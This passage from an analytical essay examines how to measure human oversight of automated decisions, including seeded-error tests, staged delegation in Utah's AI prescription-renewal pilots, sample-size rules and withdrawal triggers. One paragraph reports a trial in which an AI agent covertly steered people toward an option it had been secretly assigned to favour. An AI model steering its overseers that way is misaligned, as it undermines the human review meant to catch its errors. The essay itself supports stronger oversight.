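Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, rather than simply remove the human. The agency would then submit the evidence for both to public scrutiny. The agency should bear this burden of proof. But if it could not prove its reviewers effective, it might keep an older process in which staff make even more mistakes, so it should have to test that process as well.

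Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only part of a reviewer's job. A named official can explain a decision to a court or be fired over it, and a claimant can tell that official about a fire or an illness that isn't on the form. These benefits remain even if review rarely makes decisions more accurate on average.

Human review provides accountability only if the reviewer has some power over the case and some knowledge of it. A doctor who denied 60,000 claims in a month could not explain most of them from memory. Accountability also doesn't require a person to approve every case in advance. An insurer could make a named executive responsible for the system and let every refused customer speak to someone who can change the decision. For a $300 claim, that would probably give customers more accountability than a hurried approval they never see. The case for human approval in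 advance is much stronger when someone could lose their home, because a hearing afterwards may come too late.

### Measuring the quality of review

The easiest measure for deployers to collect is the *overrule rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Deployers can learn very little from it alone. In each row below, reviewers overrule the machine in 20 of 1,000 cases.

| | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
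|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Good system, overconfident reviewers | 20 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but setting a minimum rate would only encourage reviewers to overrule the machine at random. A sudden fall in the rate is more informative, especially if the system has not changed.

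Deployers can use time per case to detect nominal review, because nobody can read a 55-page file in 1.2 seconds. A long time doesn't confirm that a review was careful, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, as the students with the AI assistant were both faster and more accurate. Deployers should look at the whole distribution of times, because an average of four minutes could hide hundreds of instant approvals and a few very long reviews.

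A deployer can test whether reviewers judge independently by hiding the machine's recommendation on a random sample of files until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Suppose reviewers agree with the machine on 85% of these files and on 98% of similar files where they see its recommendation first. The 13-point gap shows how much the recommendation influences them. To learn whether that influence improves decisions, someone has to establish the right answer in at least some of the cases. Hiding the recommendation on every file would lose much of the time the machine saves.

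Deployers can measure *k* directly by planting errors for reviewers to catch. In November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) proposed such a test in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, for AI companies that let AI agents do more and more of their research. People would still make some decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies would give these people deliberately flawed proposals and report what share the reviewers overrode. The paper cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

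Other industries already test their reviewers on cases with known answers. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them. No AI company seems to have published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

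An insurer could run the same test on claims if it intercepts the seeded files before any customer receives a wrong decision. The errors should resemble those the system makes, perhaps copied from past appeals and sample checks. If the insurer seeds only payments with an extra zero, reviewers will score well but still miss policy exclusions the system has misread. The test should include both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every wrongful payment. To estimate *q*, the insurer also needs to include files where the recommendation is known to be correct.

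If reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. Their review would then reduce an underlying 5% error rate to between 3.0% and 3.9%, before counting any outputs they spoil. This estimate is precise enough to show that the reviewers miss most errors, but not to compare individual reviewers. Some insurers may avoid running such a test because a record that their doctors miss 70% of wrong refusals would be very useful to anyone suing them.

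## Evidence needed to widen or withdraw delegation

Planted errors measure how well reviewers work. A deployer that wants to remove the reviewers from a class of decisions needs evidence of how the system performs without them, which it can collect by reducing human checks in stages. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how, since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's AI to renew any of about 190 common medicines for $4. The state has suspended some of its rules for 12 months to allow the test.

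### Four stages

The easiest stage is a test on past cases. An insurer can run 10,000 closed claims through the system in a day and find its most obvious faults before they affect any customer. But closed files often contain notes that staff added while investigating, which a new claim would lack, so the system may look better than it is. The test also has to use the same task the system will be given. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

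Next, the system can run silently, processing live cases while staff decide them as usual without seeing its answers. The deployer learns how the system handles current claims and how many it would escalate, and can compare its answers with the staff's independent decisions. A silent run doesn't show how customers will respond, because they have no reason to tailor inflated claims to a system that doesn't decide payouts.

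In the third stage, the system proposes and a person approves. This stage exposes practical problems, such as slow reviews or prescriptions that never reach the pharmacy. Agreement between staff and system is weaker evidence here than in the silent stage, because the staff have already seen the system's suggestion.

Finally, the deployer delegates the class of decisions and audits a random sample of them. The deployer can now see for the first time how people behave when the system makes the decisions, but every error it finds has already affected someone.

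The phases in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) cover the last two stages. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives them. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes the 250-patient and 1,000-patient limits as applying to each group of medicines, which would be a much more demanding test.

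### How many cases are enough

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So after *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 cases if the auditors find no errors, and more if they find any.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.5% |
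|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 2,100 |

The deployer should choose a row before testing starts. The 600-case test requires the least testing, but a system with a true error rate of 0.25%, half the permitted maximum, would pass it only 22% of the time, compared with 57% for the 2,100-case test. Retesting after each failure also makes it more likely that a system will pass by luck. If a vendor submits ten versions that all have an error rate of exactly 0.5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will get through 600 cases without an error.

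Doctronic says its pilot has had no adverse events. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data summarised by Nonalgorithmic. Even if 600 renewals caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be one in 200. The record is also probably incomplete, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, and a patient who falls ill months later may never tell the company.

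A second Utah pilot, in which Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines, has a published rule for moving between stages. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion could pass the first test with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%. That seems acceptable because physicians still review every case soon afterwards in the second phase. Legion could pass the second test with nine disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and physicians would then check only a sample of cases.

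Ruling out rare, severe errors takes far larger samples. To show that a system makes a catastrophic mistake less than once in 10,000 cases, a deployer would need 30,000 cases without one. Making the mistake impossible is usually more practical. Both Utah pilots exclude controlled substances, and an insurer can have ordinary software block any payment larger than the claim.

Errors that affect small groups are also easy to miss. If 5% of claimants write in a second language, a random sample of 600 contains about 30 of them, and even if all 30 cases are free of errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate is about 10%. In Utah, 250 patients spread over 190 medicines would average fewer than two per medicine. Some of those medicines, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use, so it would make sense to sample them more heavily.

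The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Six hundred food spoilage claims from a calm month are weak evidence about the week after a cyclone, when one fault could affect every claim. The deployer therefore has to spread the test over different conditions and continue auditing after it delegates. A fixed number of cases per month would suit these audits better than a fixed percentage. At about 65 completed renewals a month, a 10% sample would give Doctronic's reviewers six or seven cases, and they would need more than seven years to reach 600. An insurer with 100,000 claims a month would have to check 10,000, which is more than it needs.

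### Missing outcomes

An audit can count errors only if someone can find out what the right decision was. A bank that blocks a payment seldom learns whether it was legitimate. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the process the system is supposed to improve.

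Suppose a lender's staff approved 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those defaulted. If software had approved all 1,000, the default rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how many of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted. The lender can't assume that those 200 resemble the others, because staff may have refused them for reasons that aren't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges rather than single figures for some comparisons of this kind. To get a single figure, the lender has to assume that the recorded facts account for any difference between approved and refused applicants, and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval.

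One way to obtain the missing outcomes is to release a random sample of the held payments. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, recommends adding randomness to a live system to evaluate it correctly. The bank that loosened its threshold held 4,196 more payments, of which 200 were fraudulent, but it wouldn't know how many were fraudulent. If it released a random 5% of those payments, about 210, it would see roughly 10 frauds and lose about $10,000. It could then estimate that the extra holds are worthwhile only if a wrong hold costs less than about $50, with a plausible range of $25 to $95. If the bank believes that a wrong hold costs $100, which is above that range, it has enough evidence to return to the strict threshold.

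The bank should release only low-risk payments as a test, never a transfer of someone's life savings. It should refund any customer who loses money.

Random release also works only where the outcome eventually becomes known. A loan ends in repayment or default, and a fraud victim usually complains. A paid claim for spoiled food looks the same whether or not the food spoiled, so an insurer would learn almost nothing by paying refused claims at random. It has to investigate a random sample of refusals instead, by phoning the claimants and checking the power records.

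Differences between staff can also provide evidence about refused applicants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might have approved an applicant whom another refused. If a lender assigns applications at random, and one officer approves 90% while a colleague approves 70%, the lenient officer's extra loans show how doubtful applicants turn out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead proposes learning from experts' decisions where they are very confident. That is reasonable if their confidence comes from experience, but staff who apply the same bad rule will also be consistent.

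### When staff are the standard

Deployers often count any disagreement with staff as an error. If staff get 3% of claims wrong, a perfect system will appear to be wrong 3% of the time. A system that has learned the staff's mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

The agreement rate in Doctronic's early results depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, so a second physician looked at the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if acceptance by either physician counts as agreement.

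This method gives a faulty renewal two chances to pass. If each physician independently accepts 30% of faulty renewals, 51% will be accepted by at least one. A fairer method would also send a second physician a random share of the renewals that the first one accepted. In later company data, both physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. If these were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is above 2%.

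The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, notes that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is sensible, but it makes Legion's 98% agreement target look odd. If two physicians agree only about 90% of the time, even an excellent system should fall short of 98%. If a system did reach 98%, its reviewers might have stopped forming their own opinions.

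Deployers would get better evidence if two people decided each sampled case separately, without seeing the system's answer or each other's. A senior colleague would then investigate every disagreement and some of the cases where both people and the system agreed, because all three can make the same mistake.

The investigator also needs more information than the system had. Utah's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered, so a missing blood test could mislead both the AI and the physicians. As researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic put it, "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic can reply that ordinary renewals are not very careful either, since clinicians often approve them without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise compares access to health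 records with the information clinicians routinely have. This is a fair way to judge whether the AI is better than current practice, but it doesn't make it easier to detect errors caused by information that both the AI and the physicians lacked.

### The HAIF matrix

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a general rule for how much autonomy the evidence supports. The Human–AI Integration Framework has four tiers. In Tier 1 the AI assists a person, and in Tier 2 a person reviews its output before use. Tier 3 replaces that review with sampling afterwards, and in Tier 4 the AI works within set limits, with monitoring and periodic audits. Tiers 3 and 4 are therefore full delegation.

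A team rates each type of task on four things: how well defined it is (structure), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), how bad an error would be (consequence), and how well the AI has already done this type of task (demonstrated capability).

| Structure, verifiability, capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
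| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

An AI can raise its capability rating only through work at lower tiers, no matter how well it performs elsewhere, so Doctronic's urgent-care study would not earn it autonomy over renewals. The matrix also fits some existing gates. For example, food spoilage claims are well structured and moderately easy to check. If the system has an established record, paying a claim belongs in Tier 3 because a wrong payment has low consequences, while refusing one belongs in Tier 2 because a wrong refusal has medium consequences. The system therefore pays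 claims on its own, and a person confirms refusals.

The matrix never allows full delegation when errors have high consequences, even if the AI makes fewer of them than its reviewers. Bara accepts that some systems will surpass their reviewers, and for these recommends better checking tools over "performative human review", but the matrix doesn't cover this case. It also omits some common combinations, such as a well-structured, easily checked task on which the AI's record is still emerging.

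Bara offers no field evidence for the framework and describes its thresholds as estimates that need testing. The demonstration uses an invented software team and departs from the matrix by allowing AI assistance on a high-consequence data migration where the AI's capability is only emerging. The matrix's one row for emerging capability would forbid this.

Promotion to Tier 2 takes at least three work cycles, Tier 3 five more and Tier 4 another eight, with low error rates and no critical errors. Counting cases seems more useful than counting cycles. In an invented example, a team samples two AI-written software tests, finds both correct and later discovers a fault in a third. Two correct tests are compatible with an error rate of up to 78%. The rule that promotion should be slow and demotion fast is more convincing than any of the numerical thresholds, because organisations under pressure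 tend to keep extending delegation.

### Triggers for withdrawal

A deployer should set its criteria for withdrawing delegation early, before it has savings it would want to protect. Suppose an insurer has accepted an error rate of 2% and audits 50 claims a week.

| Trigger | Possible threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Audit errors | Four or more in a week | Staff approve every refusal until someone finds the cause |
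| Complaints | Twice the usual number per 1,000 decisions | Auditors investigate the complaints and similar cases |
| Model update | Any change to the model, its instructions or its data | The new version runs silently first |
| Shift in cases | One type of claim doubles its usual share | Staff decide that type |

At an error rate of 2%, four errors in 50 would occur by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 10%, the trigger would have a 75% chance of firing in any week. If it rose only to 4%, the chance would be 14%, so the insurer should also add up its results over several months.

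Complaints arrive late, and many of the people affected never complain or appeal. A change in the kinds of cases coming in is the earliest warning, because the insurer can see it before anyone knows whether the decisions were right.

Model updates are the easiest reason for a new review to overlook, since they are normally meant as improvements. The physicians in Utah considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the physicians would not have checked the tuned system. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of this "scope creep" in a commentary described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once people have accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it with less scrutiny. HMRC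 likewise dropped the payroll check after its child benefit pilot.

Retesting after an update can take little work. If the old and new versions reach the same outcome on 9,900 of 10,000 stored cases, their error rates on those 10,000 cases can differ by at most one percentage point, and staff need to examine only the 100 cases where the outcomes differ.

The insurer also needs people who can take the work back. If it has cut its claims staff by 90%, returning every decision to the remaining staff would cause weeks of delay. Bara would have people regularly do some of the delegated work without AI, which would keep their skills current but wouldn't ensure that there are enough of them. Withdrawing only part of a class of decisions is easier, as Utah did when it removed one drug from Doctronic's list.

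Deployers rarely publish what evidence would lead them to widen or withdraw delegation. Allianz compares its Australian system's outputs with actual claim outcomes on management dashboards and plans for decommissioning systems when needed, but its account gives no error rate that would lead it to do so. If staff have seen the AI's recommendation, it has also partly shaped the outcome it is compared with. Utah is more open, at least about progress. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish a pilot's current phase and the dates it moved between phases.

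### Who can stop the system

The managers who could stop a system are often the ones whose results improve when it wrongly refuses claims. The department behind Robodebt was in a similar position.

Utah's medical licensing board asked in April for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended, having learned of it only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, and the pilot continued. The board could only ask for a suspension, whereas the state's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, a much stronger power than most regulators have over an insurer's software. But the office also brings companies into the programme, and it relied at first on data from Doctronic's own physicians. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing those data.

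An insurer would benefit from separating the power to stop a system from the power to restart it. Bara would let any team member demote a system without formal approval. An insurer that finds this too risky could limit the power to refusals. In the earlier example with 104 refusals per 1,000 claims, staff can review them all for $4,160, so a false alarm is cheap. Only someone whose pay does not depend on claims costs should be able to restart the system. An outside auditor should also draw the weekly sample, because an insurer that chooses which refusals to check can keep its measured error rate below any threshold.
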